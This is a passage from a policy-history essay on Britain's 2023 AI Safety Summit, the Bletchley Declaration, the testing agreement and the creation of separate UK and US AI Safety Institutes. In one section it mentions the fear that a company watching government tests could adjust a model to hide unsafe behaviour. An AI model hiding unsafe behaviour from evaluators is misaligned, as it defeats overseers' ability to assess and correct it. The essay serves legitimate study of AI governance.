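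The alarm about AI was probably real as well. Sanchez-Graells thought that claims of an existential threat had "jolted" a prime minister with a pro-technology reputation into action. Shortly before the trip, Matt Clifford, Sunak's AI adviser, told a television interviewer that within two years AI might help people make bioweapons or launch cyberattacks that could "kill many humans". Sunak also had a personal interest in the subject. He liked to mention that he had doubled the number of AI scholarships as Chancellor, and Deputy Prime Minister Oliver Dowden said that Sunak had put AI safety "at the forefront of his ambitions". After leaving office, Sunak sought advice from the Advisory Committee on Business Appointments about a paid post as senior adviser to Anthropic (*Business Appointment Application*, 2025). This fits a lasting interest in AI, but it is poor evidence of his motives in 2023.

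### What Britain could not offer

An authority in London would have had little power over the frontier AI companies. OpenAI and Anthropic are American, and DeepMind, although based in London, belongs to Google. Britain could have regulated what they did or sold in Britain, but the white paper had just advised against new legal requirements, and the companies' promise of access to their models was voluntary. Eisenhower could offer nuclear material to countries that joined the IAEA, but Britain had no comparable technology that other states needed and couldn't get elsewhere. An AI inspectorate would have needed the backing of the United States, where most of those companies were, and the US government had offered only to attend a summit.

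The British market was also too small to make up for this. A company may accept strict rules rather than lose the EU's roughly 450 million people, but Britain has fewer than 70 million. Even the EU could not be sure that companies would comply. Information Age reported that Altman had recently suggested OpenAI might leave Europe if the EU classed its technology as high-risk, and had then backtracked. A company would have lost much less by leaving only Britain. *The Economist*, in an article that The Week excerpted, welcomed Sunak's energy but doubted that Britain could become a global hub, because American dominance in technology "exerts a steady pull on capital, people and ideas".

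Sunak also had little time. The law required a general election by January 2025, and his party was far behind in the polls. Founding the IAEA had taken almost four years, so the next government would probably have had to finish any treaty negotiations that Sunak began in June 2023, but he could hold a summit and build up a taskforce within his own term. This helps explain why a government that wanted visible results would favour things it could do alone. It is only part of the explanation, because Britain could have proposed a panel like the IPCC, which needed no new treaty.

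The Institute for Government (2023), a London think tank, called the attempt to lead the global response to AI "a bold move by Sunak – and a risky one". Britain would risk much less by promising only a meeting.

### September: five objectives and an "international offer"

In August the government chose Clifford and Jonathan Black, a former senior diplomat, to lead the preparations, according to The Express Tribune's *Britain appoints tech expert, diplomat to spearhead its AI summit* (2023), a Reuters report. On 4 September, as they began formal talks with other countries and some of the companies, the UK government published five objectives for the summit:

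- a shared understanding of the risks of frontier AI and of the need for action
- a process for further international collaboration, "including how best to support national and international frameworks"
- measures that individual organisations should take to make frontier AI safer
- areas for joint safety research, including evaluation of models and new standards
- a demonstration of how safe AI can do good around the world

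Governments could have created an international body under the second objective if they had wanted one. But its wording made national and international frameworks equally acceptable, and governments can follow a process for collaboration for years without founding anything. The fourth objective, joint research, suited a national testing team well because governments can do research together while each keeps its own staff and laboratory.

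In its *Introduction to the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published later in September, the UK government said that existing international processes and national policies should deal with risks outside the summit's focus, and that the summit should be "complementary and not duplicative" of them. It welcomed voluntary measures for companies "on an interim basis" while understanding of the technology developed. In a written statement to the UK Parliament, ministers promised to build on work at the UN, OECD, G7 and G20 by agreeing "practical next steps". On institutions, this was close to the March white paper, although Britain had since added a summit and a taskforce with growing ambitions.

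Dowden described those ambitions to the UN General Assembly on 22 September. The taskforce, by then called the Frontier AI Taskforce, was developing the capacity for outside "red-teaming" of frontier models, which means deliberately attacking them to find weaknesses. Dowden (2023), in *Deputy Prime Minister Oliver Dowden’s speech to the UN General Assembly*, hoped that the taskforce would become "a permanent institutional structure, with an international offer", but he did not explain the offer. Peltz (2023), in *Britain uses UN speech*, an Associated Press report, took him to mean that the taskforce could develop expertise that other countries could use.

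Dowden was speaking in the hall where Eisenhower had proposed the IAEA seventy years earlier, but the only institution he described was British. Parts of his speech hinted at something on the IAEA's scale. He said that AI required "a new form of multilateralism" and that governments needed to meet more often than once a year. He also argued that companies "must not mark their own homework" and that only nation states could give reassurance on the most serious national security concerns. He was proud that the taskforce had brought leading researchers together with the head of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, and thought it important to build this capacity "in liberal, democratic countries".

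The member states of an international authority would have negotiated its powers and voted on its budget. With an international offer, Britain would instead pay for the work, choose which countries to help and be free to stop at any time. Other governments would receive expertise but have no vote on which models the taskforce tested or what counted as dangerous.

This arrangement gave Britain the usual advantages of a national body, which is quick to set up and can keep information secret. Companies were also more likely to cooperate with one friendly government than with dozens. But Britain gained no authority over anyone else. If its taskforce found a dangerous ability in an American model, it could warn the company and the American government, and neither would be obliged to act.

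## October 2023: from a shared institute to two national ones

### A denial and a draft agenda

On 3 October, four weeks before the summit, Matt Clifford ruled out the kind of organisation that newspapers had described in June. Clifford, Sunak's AI adviser, was now helping to lead the preparations. He wrote on X that the summit was about international collaboration, not "a single new international institution", and argued that most countries would want their own capability.

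A week later The Guardian described a draft agenda that mentioned an "AI Safety Institute". According to Computing's *Government trying to formalise AI risks before November summit*, a trade-press summary of the story, the institute was meant to ensure that national security agencies could properly evaluate frontier models. Sunak's advisers had travelled to China, the EU and the United States to negotiate a joint statement on AI's risks, and were also promoting a global role for the British taskforce. At the end of the summit, "like-minded" countries would debate how their security agencies could scrutinise AI.

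Neither the post nor the agenda makes clear who would have owned the institute. Press reports that autumn also described a body that would grow out of the Frontier AI Taskforce and help more than one government assess national security risks. But several governments can use an institute that belongs to only one of them, and Dowden had offered roughly that at the UN in September. Clifford's post fits this reading, because he ruled out a single institution for everyone but left room for a British institute with foreign users and for other countries' institutes beside it. No published document shows Britain proposing a jointly owned institute.

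Clifford's later writing and testimony suggest the same. Shortly before the summit, in The House's *Britain can become a leader in AI safety*, he called for "international public sector capacity" to evaluate AI, gave the British taskforce as his example and mentioned no new international body. A week after the summit, he told MPs that in the summer the organisers would probably have been happy just to put AI safety on the international agenda, according to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023). His testimony matches what he wrote before the summit, although organisers have an obvious reason to describe their original hopes as modest afterwards. Clifford also took on the summit only in August, well after the June reports.

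### Sunak's speech of 26 October

Sunak announced the institute at the Royal Society in London, six days before the summit opened. He said it would be the world's first and would be "right here in the UK". Sunak argued in *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023), much as Dowden had at the UN, that companies should not be marking their own homework. He added, "Only nation states have the power and legitimacy to keep their people safe." Taken literally, that is an argument against any international inspectorate, although Sunak was using it to argue against leaving the tests to companies.

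He also refused to "rush to regulate", asking how anyone could write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand. This weighed against an agency like the IAEA, which needs rules to enforce, because Britain was not ready to write such rules even for itself.

Sunak's "ultimate goal" was a more international approach, in which partners would work together to ensure AI systems were safe before release. He promised to make the institute's work available to the world, and he proposed an expert panel, inspired by the IPCC, to report on the science. But he presented the institute itself as a national asset. The companies had given Britain privileged access to their models, "uniquely in the world", and leadership in safe AI would attract jobs and investment. Britain would lose some of that advantage as soon as another government could test the same models.

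Chatham House concluded on the same day that neither the summit nor the new institute would deliver an international regulatory framework, though both could be important first steps.

Also on 26 October, the White House announced that Vice President Kamala Harris would travel to Britain for the summit. Allen (2023) said in *Statement by Press Secretary to the Vice President Kirsten Allen* that the trip would advance the administration's "global leadership" on AI, and that Harris would give a major policy speech in London the day before she went to Bletchley Park.

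### The American order and the American institute

On 30 October, Biden signed an executive order on AI. A president cannot make new law alone but can direct departments to act under existing laws. GZERO Media's *Did the US steal the UK's AI thunder* counted six departments that the order gave tasks to. Most of the tasks were studies, reports and recommendations. But the order also used the Defense Production Act of 1950 to make developers of the most powerful models report their safety test results to the government. Britain had no comparable requirement, and its taskforce relied on the companies' goodwill.

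The order's timing was deliberate. Harris had been asking since June how quickly the White House could finish it, one official told *Politico* (article reprinted in the Tech Oversight Project's *FLASHBACK*, 2024). Her aides said she "doesn't like to come empty handed" on foreign trips.

On 1 November, the US AI Safety Institute was announced by Harris at the American embassy in London and by Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo to the delegates at Bletchley Park. It would be part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that develops technical standards and has no power to regulate AI companies. Its first tasks, set by the executive order, were to help develop standards for testing models and for authenticating AI-generated content, and to provide environments where researchers could test models. On 2 November, NIST began recruiting companies,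 universities and non-profit organisations for a consortium (NIST, 2023).

Congress passed no law to create the institute. This made it quick to found, but also meant that a later administration could close it or change its purpose without asking Congress.

The US Department of Commerce's *At the Direction of President Biden, Department of Commerce to Establish U.S* (2023) also said that the institute would work with "similar institutes in ally and partner nations", starting with the British one, to align and coordinate their work. The Americans thus assumed from the first day that allies would have institutes of their own. In *Remarks by Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo at the AI Safety Summit 2023*, Raimondo (2023) promised a formal partnership with the British institute, which the two governments agreed in 2024.

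### Command Paper 960

Britain launched its institute on 2 November. Michelle Donelan, the Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology, presented its founding document, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), to Parliament as Command Paper 960. The institute's mission was "to minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. It would evaluate advanced models, do basic safety research and exchange information with other governments, companies, academics and the public.

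Several of the paper's promises were international. The institute would share the results of its evaluations and research with countries where the models would be used. It would house the secretariat for the State of the Science report, and it might help to set up a geographically diverse panel of experts to assess risks and attack models to find weaknesses. Ministers also hoped that the institute's evidence would "lay the foundations for technically grounded international governance". Under this plan, international governance would come after the evidence, much as Jack Clark had recommended to the Security Council in July.

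According to the paper, the institute would make Britain a "global hub" for safety research and so strengthen its position in a technology that ministers considered strategically important. It would also help British businesses and public services adopt AI sooner, because safer systems would win more trust. "Global hub" here refers to Britain's own role, though it is the phrase that sounds most like the June idea of an authority in London. In the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, Sunak called the institute itself a global hub, but neither document gives another country a share in running it.

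The arrangements for control and money were entirely British:

- **Origin.** The taskforce became the institute "as of today", with its research team as the core and Ian Hogarth still in the chair. This took no treaty and no Act of Parliament.
- **Money.** Emran Mian, the senior official responsible, told MPs that £100 million covered the current financial year and the next. The government would then continue the taskforce's 2024–25 funding as an annual amount until the end of the decade, provided the institute could show that it still needed it.
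- **Accountability.** The institute belonged to Donelan's department, and it was British MPs who questioned Mian about it on 8 November.
- **Secrets.** It would draw on the defence and intelligence services, because only governments could run evaluations that required very sensitive knowledge.
- **Sharing.** Other countries would receive findings where this could be done "safely, securely and appropriately", and Britain would judge when that was.

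Foreign experts could take part as individuals. Yoshua Bengio, who is Canadian, sat on the taskforce's advisory board, which now passed to the institute. But an adviser does not represent a government, and a future British government could cut the institute's funding in an ordinary spending round.

The paper also limited what the institute could do at home. The institute was "not a regulator", would not declare any system safe and would take no responsibility for decisions to release one. Ministers could hardly have offered other countries an inspectorate with these limits. They also had no plans to change those limits by law, since the legislative programme of 7 November contained no AI bill.

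Five governments issued statements supporting the launch of the British institute, but none spoke of joining it. Singapore agreed to work with the institute on tools for evaluating frontier models, and Raimondo promised that the American and British institutes would work "in lockstep". Canada and Japan said they looked forward to working with Britain. The German government said it was "interestedly taking notice" and wanted to explore cooperation.

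By then Britain was encouraging other countries to set up their own institutes. Sifted's *The UK and US are setting up national AI safety institutes* reported, citing an official involved in the talks, that British officials would try to persuade many governments to do so. The UK government's *Safety testing chair's statement of session outcomes, 2 November 2023* promised to help other countries "develop their own capability". Britain would have had little reason to help create competitors if it still hoped to turn its own institute into the world's testing agency.

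AI companies might have preferred fewer institutes, since *Politico* reported that they worried in private about a proliferation of government bodies wanting to inspect their technology. One international tester would have spared them repeated negotiations, which were slow even with one friendly government. Clifford told MPs that the access agreements with the three leading laboratories were "hugely complex" because of commercial secrets, intellectual property and security. But these difficulties would have been worse with a tester that answered to many governments. Britain had not asked for model weights, because it could run its tests with the kind of access the public would have. An international staff would have had to win the same trust from the start.

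### The American wish to lead

The most common explanation for the two institutes is that the United States would not let Britain lead. According to Bloomberg's *Rishi Sunak Finds US Reluctant to Give Ground on AI Safety* (2023), the summit showed that the United States was reluctant to give a close ally much of a leadership role. Anand Menon, director of the think tank UK in a Changing Europe, said that the United States had "definitely cut across the summit" and called the timing of its announcements insensitive.

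Raimondo told the summit that while countries had to work together on global problems, "we will compete as nations". The remark is weaker evidence that rivalry led to separate institutes than it seems, because she was conceding that countries compete while arguing that they should cooperate. Her prepared text makes the same argument, saying that even as "nations compete vigorously", they must search for global solutions. In the same speech she promised the partnership with Britain. She also recalled that the superpowers had created "global mechanisms of assurance" in the nuclear age, but she did not propose one for AI.

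Harris's speech is better evidence that the administration was unlikely to place its AI policies under an authority in London, because it shows that the administration wanted other countries to adopt them. In *Remarks by the Vice President on the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, Harris (2023) said that the administration intended its domestic AI policies to "serve as a model for global policy". Her aides told *Politico* that the American approach should be the blueprint for every country, including Britain. She also challenged the summit's agenda by arguing that AI safety had to cover the "full spectrum" of risks, such as wrongful arrests after biased facial recognition, as well as threats to humanity as a whole. Bloomberg reported that she spoke away from the conference to get more press attention.

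The United States also had the stronger position. Bloomberg cited Stanford University figures that the British AI industry attracted $4.4 billion of investment in 2022, less than a tenth of the American total. The new order also gave the US government a legal right to American companies' test results, so an international body could have offered it little information about them that it could not get at home.

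Officials in both governments denied that the United States had ambushed Britain. A British official told Bloomberg that Washington had informed London of its plan months earlier and that the announcement was timed to coincide with the summit. An American official said the two governments had worked very closely on both the summit and the new policies. Sunak called the American institute "a very welcome development" and said close work between the two was what he had wanted from the summit. Clifford described weekly and then daily contact with the White House and the Commerce Department, and called Raimondo's speech a "full-throated endorsement" of British leadership.

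Mian gave MPs a slightly different account, saying that the United States had "confirmed shortly before the summit" that it would create an institute. Both versions can be true if Washington mentioned the idea in the summer and made a firm decision in October. The officials had reason to deny a quarrel between allies, so their word alone is weak evidence that there wasn't one.

The early warning, if it happened, rules out a last-minute American surprise, but American plans may still have had an influence. If British officials knew by September that the United States was going to build its own institute, they also knew that a single institute for the allies was unrealistic. Clifford's statement that most countries would want their own capability could then have been partly a sensible adjustment to the plans of Britain's most important ally, or it could equally have been what he thought anyway.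 The public evidence does not show which.

The United States clearly wanted to lead, but there is little documentation to show that this defeated a British plan. Matthew Gill gave a balanced assessment in *Rishi Sunak’s AI summit gamble paid off*, a comment for the Institute for Government. He thought that other countries had "humoured as much as embraced" Britain's aspirations to global leadership, and that Britain had little chance of leading a regime that included the United States and China. But he also thought the summit's results were at the upper end of what had seemed plausible two weeks earlier.

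### What membership would have required of Washington

The United States can join an international organisation in more than one way, but in late 2023 each would have been difficult if the body had real powers. A treaty under the US Constitution needs the consent of two thirds of the senators voting, which the Senate gave to the IAEA's Statute in 1957. Democrats and their allies held 51 of the 100 seats in 2023, so a treaty would have needed at least 16 Republican votes if every senator voted.

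A president can also join by executive agreement. Congress can authorise one by ordinary majorities in both houses, but Republicans controlled the House of Representatives, which removed its Speaker on 3 October, the day of Clifford's post, and took until 25 October to elect another. A president can make agreements on some matters on his own authority, and that would probably have been enough for exchanging research or coordinating tests between agencies. But giving foreign inspectors new powers over American companies would have required a change in domestic law.

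Any of these routes would also have required money from Congress, because the administration can spend only what Congress appropriates. In October 2023 the federal government was running on a temporary funding law that expired on 17 November. The new American institute needed money too, but it could start inside NIST with existing staff and premises.

These obstacles applied mainly to an inspectorate like the IAEA or a jointly funded laboratory like CERN. The United States had joined the Global Partnership on AI in 2020 without a treaty, and it could have joined a scientific panel almost as easily. American constitutional law therefore helps to explain why governments did not found a strong international body at Bletchley, but it does not explain why they did not set up a weaker one, such as a scientific panel.

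There is no public record that Britain asked the United States to join either kind. The two governments' official statements and the testimony of Clifford and Mian mention no such request, and neither Bloomberg nor *Politico* reported one. Britain may have asked privately, since diplomats often test an idea informally and drop it if the reply is discouraging. But nobody has produced evidence that the United States refused, and the obstacles in Congress may never have come up because no one put a proposal to the White House.

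The Center for Strategic and International Studies commentary *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 2* reports that South Korea's science minister, Lee Jong-ho, publicly called for an international AI organisation under the United Nations on the first day of the summit. The proposal carried some weight because South Korea was to host the next summit, but governments did not adopt it at Bletchley.

### The G7 code and the EU's AI Act

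On 30 October, the day of Biden's order, the G7 leaders also endorsed guiding principles and a code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. These came out of the Hiroshima Process, which the G7 had begun that May under Japan's presidency. Under the voluntary code, developers should identify and reduce risks, report vulnerabilities, invest in security and share information responsibly.

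The code addressed much of what a new international body might have started with, and it had the support of the governments Britain most needed. The US Department of Commerce credited Raimondo with a leading role in shaping it. In her London speech, Harris named the G7 and the United Nations as forums where the United States would continue to work on AI safety. The G7 suited Washington because the United States was already a member and would not have to pay for a new organisation.

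The code still left work for an international body, because the G7 had no staff of its own to test models or check whether companies were following the code. A policymaker familiar with the talks told CSIS that binding international rules were unlikely any time soon, and that the code was meant to create a common language for more ambitious proposals later, starting with like-minded allies and then expanding to other countries. The code reduced the pressure to found an international body at Bletchley mostly because it let governments show progress without one.

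The European Union had a stronger reason to avoid committing to a British authority. It was in the last weeks of negotiating the AI Act, which had its own enforcement arrangements. Clifford told MPs that the negotiators still had to decide how, if at all, to regulate the most powerful general-purpose models. Until they decided, the European Commission could hardly promise anyone else the power to regulate those models. Věra Jourová, one of the Commission's vice-presidents, told Sifted that the EU wanted a "permanent research structure" under the Act, and that this structure would have to cooperate with the British and American institutes to avoid duplication.

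France and Canada each already had a centre of expertise under the Global Partnership on AI. Jean-Noël Barrot, France's junior minister for digital issues, called the proposal for a network of such bodies "very useful". A network would have let France and the EU keep what they were building, while a single authority in London would have meant giving some of it up, only a few years after Britain had left the EU. CSIS also doubted that Britain could act as an independent arbiter, because its security policy and commercial interests were so close to those of the United States.

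Few G7 leaders came to Bletchley Park. Biden sent Harris, and Bloomberg noted that Italy's Giorgia Meloni was the only G7 head of government besides Sunak to attend in person, although Ursula von der Leyen came for the European Commission. The leaders of Japan, South Korea and Singapore joined the second day by video, according to a White House press-pool report published by the American Presidency Project (2023). Sunak therefore had about half a dozen leaders with him.

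The absences suggest that the summit was not a high priority for Paris, Berlin or Ottawa, but they probably did not prevent the creation of an international body. Officials and ambassadors can draft a founding treaty, as they did for the IAEA, and leaders need only approve the result. Sunak's advisers had spent October negotiating a joint statement about risks, and the summit had no draft charter for the missing leaders to sign.

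## Bletchley Park: one declaration for all, testing for allies

About 150 people from governments, companies, universities and civil society came to Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023, according to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). Britain arranged the programme so that China could join most of it but not the talks on testing models. Clifford and Mian explained this design to the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee on 8 November.

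### An open day and a divided day

Clifford said the organisers wanted the first day to be "broad and inclusive". China's vice minister of science and technology, Wu Zhaohui, spoke at the opening session. Xinhua's *China calls for AI safety cooperation at summit* reported that his delegation wanted countries to cooperate on AI safety and developing countries to have a larger say. Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences chaired one of the eight roundtables. His group concluded that developers must test new frontier models rigorously and in secure conditions, according to the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023).

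The second day had two tracks. Donelan, the technology secretary, chaired a session without companies, where ministers from all the countries agreed on the State of the Science report. Sunak chaired the other, where like-minded countries and AI companies discussed security and agreed on testing.

Britain did not disclose that China was present on the second day. Wu was missing from the list of participants, the official handshakes and the group photograph, and his ministry disclosed only the following day that he had attended a ministerial meeting, according to Reuters' *China Took Part in Leaders' AI Meeting* (2023). The ministry declined to say why China had not agreed to the testing proposal, which left it unclear whether China had refused or had never been asked.

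Clifford told MPs that there was "no disagreement" and that the organisers had always planned a session for like-minded countries only. He had a reason to deny a quarrel, but earlier evidence supports him. The draft agenda that The Guardian described in October already ended with like-minded countries discussing security. On the first day of the summit, Dowden told Bloomberg TV that it "might not be appropriate for China to join" some sessions. China's absence from the testing agreement is therefore not evidence that it rejected testing. CSIS's *The AI Seoul Summit* records that the hosts of the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, used the same arrangement, inviting China only to the ministers' meeting.

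The two tracks also helped Sunak at home, where some British lawmakers had asked whether China should be in meetings about sensitive technology. Sunak (2023) argued in *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit* that a serious strategy had to begin with "engaging all the world's leading AI powers". He could say this while keeping the security talks among allies.

### What the declaration commits countries to

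Governments published the Bletchley Declaration on the first day. Its agreed description of frontier AI, which Clifford said had been contentious beforehand, covers highly capable general-purpose models, and some narrower systems, that match or exceed the most advanced models of the day. The signatories accepted that such models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" through deliberate misuse or because people fail to control them. They were especially worried about cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation.

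In the text, the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), countries promise to:

- identify the risks they are all concerned about and build a shared scientific understanding of them
- build "respective risk-based policies across our countries", including tools for safety testing and expertise in the public sector
- support an "internationally inclusive network of scientific research" on frontier AI safety
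- keep talking to each other, and meet again in 2024

The second promise leaves policy to each country, and the signatories expected their approaches to differ with national circumstances and laws. They wanted to cooperate through "existing international fora and other relevant initiatives", a phrase the short document uses four times. They did not promise to found an international body, though a future one could perhaps count as a relevant initiative.

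The declaration also sets no safety standard. It does not require governments to test models or companies to submit them, and only encourages developers to be open about how they measure and reduce dangerous abilities. It provides no money and no way to check whether countries keep their promises. "It is not a treaty," Clifford told MPs, and it creates no formal obligations.

Counts of the signatories vary between 28 and 29. The official list has 29 entries, but one is the European Union, so 28 countries, including Britain, joined in November 2023. The UK government (2023) gave the same figure in its press release on the day they joined. New Zealand became the 29th country on 23 October 2024.

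Getting China and the United States to describe the dangers in the same words was an achievement, and CSIS thought it gave them a common language for discussing shared interests. But Clifford acknowledged that the organisers had to keep the text "relatively high-level" to get agreement. He named three questions on which countries still disagreed: whether developers should release powerful models openly, whether problems such as bias and unequal economic effects count as safety issues, and what to do when a handful of companies in the United States, London and China make the models that everyone else uses. An international body with real powers would have had to take a position on at least the first two.

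Participants discussed stronger measures, according to the chair's summary. They agreed that the world needed common safety standards that scientists could measure, and several thought voluntary commitments would eventually have to become law. Another suggestion was that, in some circumstances, governments should presume a model dangerous until it was proved safe, and make it pass through "gates" before release. Participants left these ideas to later summits. The summary lists eight topics for those summits, and a new international organisation is not among them, although South Korea's science minister had called for one on the first day.

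### The testing agreement

Ten countries and the European Union took part in the testing agreement. The countries were the G7 members (Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan and the United States), Australia, Singapore and South Korea. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the official statement of the agreement, lists ten company names, but Google DeepMind belongs to Google, so there were nine companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI. Seven of them had already made voluntary safety commitments to the White House. Britain added Mistral, a young French company that releases models openly, and Elon Musk's xAI.

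Cuéllar (2023), then president of the Carnegie Endowment, wrote in *The UK AI Safety Summit Opened a New Chapter in AI Diplomacy* that 28 governments, including China, had joined the commitment on testing. The official statement shows that he was mistaken, even though he had attended Sunak's closed session.

Under the agreement, each government is to ensure that outside evaluators test the frontier models "developed within their countries" before and after release. The tests should cover dangers to national security and public safety, as well as serious harm to society. Governments plan to share results with other countries where the model will be available if they can do so safely, the same condition the British institute had set for itself. They also plan to exchange staff, work on common methods and develop shared standards "in due course".

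Because responsibility depends on where a model is developed, most of the work fell to the United States, home to eight of the nine companies. France had Mistral, and Britain had Google DeepMind's London headquarters. The other seven countries had no company in the session and depended on what those three governments chose to share.

Clifford explained to MPs how much access the testers needed. Governments should be able to test a model in whatever form the public will get it:

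- If the company will offer it only as a chatbot, testers can use the chatbot.
- If customers will be able to fine-tune the model, which means training it further on their own data, testers must be able to do so too.
- If the company will release the model openly, testers need the full model, including its weights.

The companies' commitments were vague. Clifford told MPs that they had agreed in the statement to provide access for pre-deployment testing, which is evaluation before a model's public release, but the statement contains no such sentence. The chair's summary comes closer. It records that companies would support "appropriate independent evaluation and testing" of their next models, but it does not define "appropriate". Clifford also said that the agreement was not binding and that the parties could in theory "renege and walk away from it tomorrow".

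Some AI companies did cooperate with the British institute. By January 2025 it had tested 16 models, including at least three unreleased frontier models, according to TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025). That was more than any government had managed before, but the companies still decided which models the institute could access and when.

### Could governments test models together with China?

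OpenAI had spent six months testing GPT-4, the model behind the paid version of ChatGPT, before releasing it. Clifford called this responsible but told MPs it was not enough, because competition would push companies to test for less time and companies did not know enough about the most extreme cyber and biological threats to test for them. Sunak had made a similar point in October, saying that "only governments can properly assess the risks to national security" (quoted in ITPro's *Rishi Sunak’s stance on AI goes against the demands of businesses*).

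If governments have to test because they know secrets, they will be careful about whom they test with. British officials did not publish this argument in full, but their statements suggest something like the following:

1. Testing a model for its usefulness in making weapons or attacking computer systems draws on secret knowledge.
2. States share such knowledge only with allies.
3. Therefore an international body that includes China could not do these tests.

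The first premise is only partly true. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) agree in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* that tests for chemical, biological and nuclear dangers involve sensitive information that could leak to a partner. But British testers did a good deal of their testing without using such information directly. TIME reports that they put no classified information into the companies' models. Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, explained that they could ask about a harmless virus, because a model that gives expert help with a harmless virus can also give it with a dangerous one.

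Secret information may still help testers choose a harmless substitute that is close enough to the real threat. The American government evidently thought some tests needed such information, since in October 2024 it told its institute to work with the National Security Agency on classified evaluations. Probably only a small part of testing needs secret information, but that part may matter most for the worst dangers.

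The second premise is roughly right about secrets, but rivals have often shared knowledge closely related to them. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union the basic design of permissive action links, devices that prevent the unauthorized detonation of nuclear weapons. Bucknall and colleagues note that both sides gained from preventing accidents, and that the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing sensitive details of the weapons.

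AI tests are harder to separate from the dangerous knowledge. To find the worst a model can do, testers use techniques that bring out its full ability, and a rival could use the same techniques to improve its own models. A good numerical test of a dangerous ability would also let anyone trying to build a model with that ability measure their progress.

The conclusion follows for a body whose staff pool their countries' secrets and run the tests together. A body could instead set common standards and leave each state to test its own companies' models in private. Bucknall and colleagues think rivals can work on shared protocols and verification methods more safely than on joint evaluations, partly because protocols mostly contain what everyone already knows. Clifford seems to have had a similar idea. He thought it unlikely that China would ever come under the same testing regime, but said the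 two regimes' standards "may align over time", which would be "a good thing".

Shared standards are also difficult, because states use standard-setting to help their own industries and each side would want to know that the other was really applying the agreed tests. Cuéllar recalls that the leaders in Sunak's session discussed how to "trust but verify". *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) identifies more than 20 ways to check compliance and considers how to protect the secrets of companies and states. Many technical problems remain open, however, and some checks would miss systems that a state runs in secret, such as those for cyberattacks. Evaluation was also still immature, as Jack Clark had warned the Security Council in July, and Mian told MPs that there was "a lot to learn" about it. This was a good reason to wait before writing detailed standards, whether or not China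 took part.

Secrecy also does little to explain why the allies founded no joint institute of their own. Security services withhold some information even from friendly governments, but Britain trusted the countries in Sunak's session enough to discuss security with them. They could have set up a common body for the less sensitive tests. Instead, each agreed to take responsibility for the models developed at home. The American decision to create a separate institute explains this choice better than fear of China does.

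### Two separate markets

Clifford told MPs that China's absence from the testing talks was mainly "a jurisdictional issue". He said Chinese AI companies did not serve customers outside China and Western ones did not serve customers inside it. They were "in two separate universes", so each side could deal with its own companies.

This was a reasonable description of the leading American chatbots, which were not available in China, but it leaves out models that anyone can download, such as those of Mistral and the Chinese company 01.AI. On the first day, the roundtable on international action, which Cuéllar chaired, had concluded that a system created in one country "can be easily and quickly deployed in another" and that open-source models spread fast. *Rival powers agree that AI poses new risks* (2023), a comment published by the University of Southampton, cites the uptake of Chinese AI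 outside Western democracies as a reason China had to be at the summit.

Even completely separate markets would not contain the harm. If someone used a Chinese model to make a contagious virus, the disease could reach Britain whether or not anyone there could buy the model. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* notes more generally that a state that is careful with its own AI may still face the same hazards from other states' systems, and will also have weakened its own industry.

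The explanation also does not fit the guest list. Western companies had customers in Brazil and India, but neither government was in Sunak's session. Of the 28 countries at the summit, 18 were not in the session. The European Union was, but only three of those 18 (Ireland, the Netherlands and Spain) were members. Clifford also described the participants as countries with "aligned values and long-standing security co-operation", which better explains how Britain chose them.

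Jurisdiction was an obstacle because Britain could not make a Chinese company submit a model for testing, nor could China make OpenAI do so. Clifford thought China already had much stricter rules for its own companies than any Western country did, partly because it censors speech, but these rules gave other governments no access to the companies' models. Only an agreement between states could have changed that, so the lack of jurisdiction is as much a reason for an international inspectorate as against one.

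### What the companies would accept

Even a government that had persuaded its allies would still have needed the companies to agree. When Sunak announced in June 2023 that three laboratories would give Britain "early or priority access" to their models, officials had agreed on that wording without settling what it meant. According to TIME, Britain then asked for the models' weights, which would have allowed a much deeper examination than typing in questions.

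The laboratories refused to share their model weights with Britain. The weights were their most valuable property, and they had spent millions of dollars protecting them from theft. They also feared that if one government got the weights, many others would ask for the same, "democratic or not". Britain dropped the request when it became clear that testers could run the tests they wanted through a chat interface, and officials privately admitted that asking had been a mistake. They thought keeping the companies friendly was more important, because the institute could not work without them.

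TIME published this account more than a year later and does not identify its source for the negotiations, but other evidence supports it. Bloomberg Law's *UK Seeks Greater Access to AI Companies' Technology* (2023), a summary of a *Financial Times* report from late September, says officials were negotiating to examine the models' internal workings and developers were worried about trade secrets and cyberattacks. This suggests the dispute lasted well into the autumn. When Clifford told MPs in November that Britain was not asking for the weights, he did not mention that it had asked before.

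Britain, for its part, worried that companies might watch the tests on their servers. Some researchers feared that a company could then adjust a model to hide unsafe behaviour. The two sides agreed that the companies would keep no logs of the tests and would not ask individual testers to identify themselves. In return, the testers would not enter classified information.

An international body would have found it much harder to reassure companies that feared giving many governments access to their models. A company that gave its weights to an agency with 28 member states, or as many as the IAEA has, would have had to trust the agency's security and its staff from every one of those states. Chat access alone would have worried the companies less, but they would still have had to either accept anonymous testers from rival states or keep logs that revealed the testers' questions. Britain could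 avoid this choice because the companies had reason to trust one friendly government that also wanted their investment.

### One model and one biological test

To see the practical difficulties, suppose an American company has trained a new model and wants to release it as a chatbot in three months. Evaluators want to know whether the model could help someone without expert training make a biological weapon.

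Inspectors first need access to the model. The British institute can ask the company, which may agree to connect it to the model on the company's servers. An international inspectorate could also ask, but a right to test would have to come from American law, because the company is in the United States. If the company planned to release the weights openly, the inspectors would need the full model before the release, and computers secure enough to hold it.

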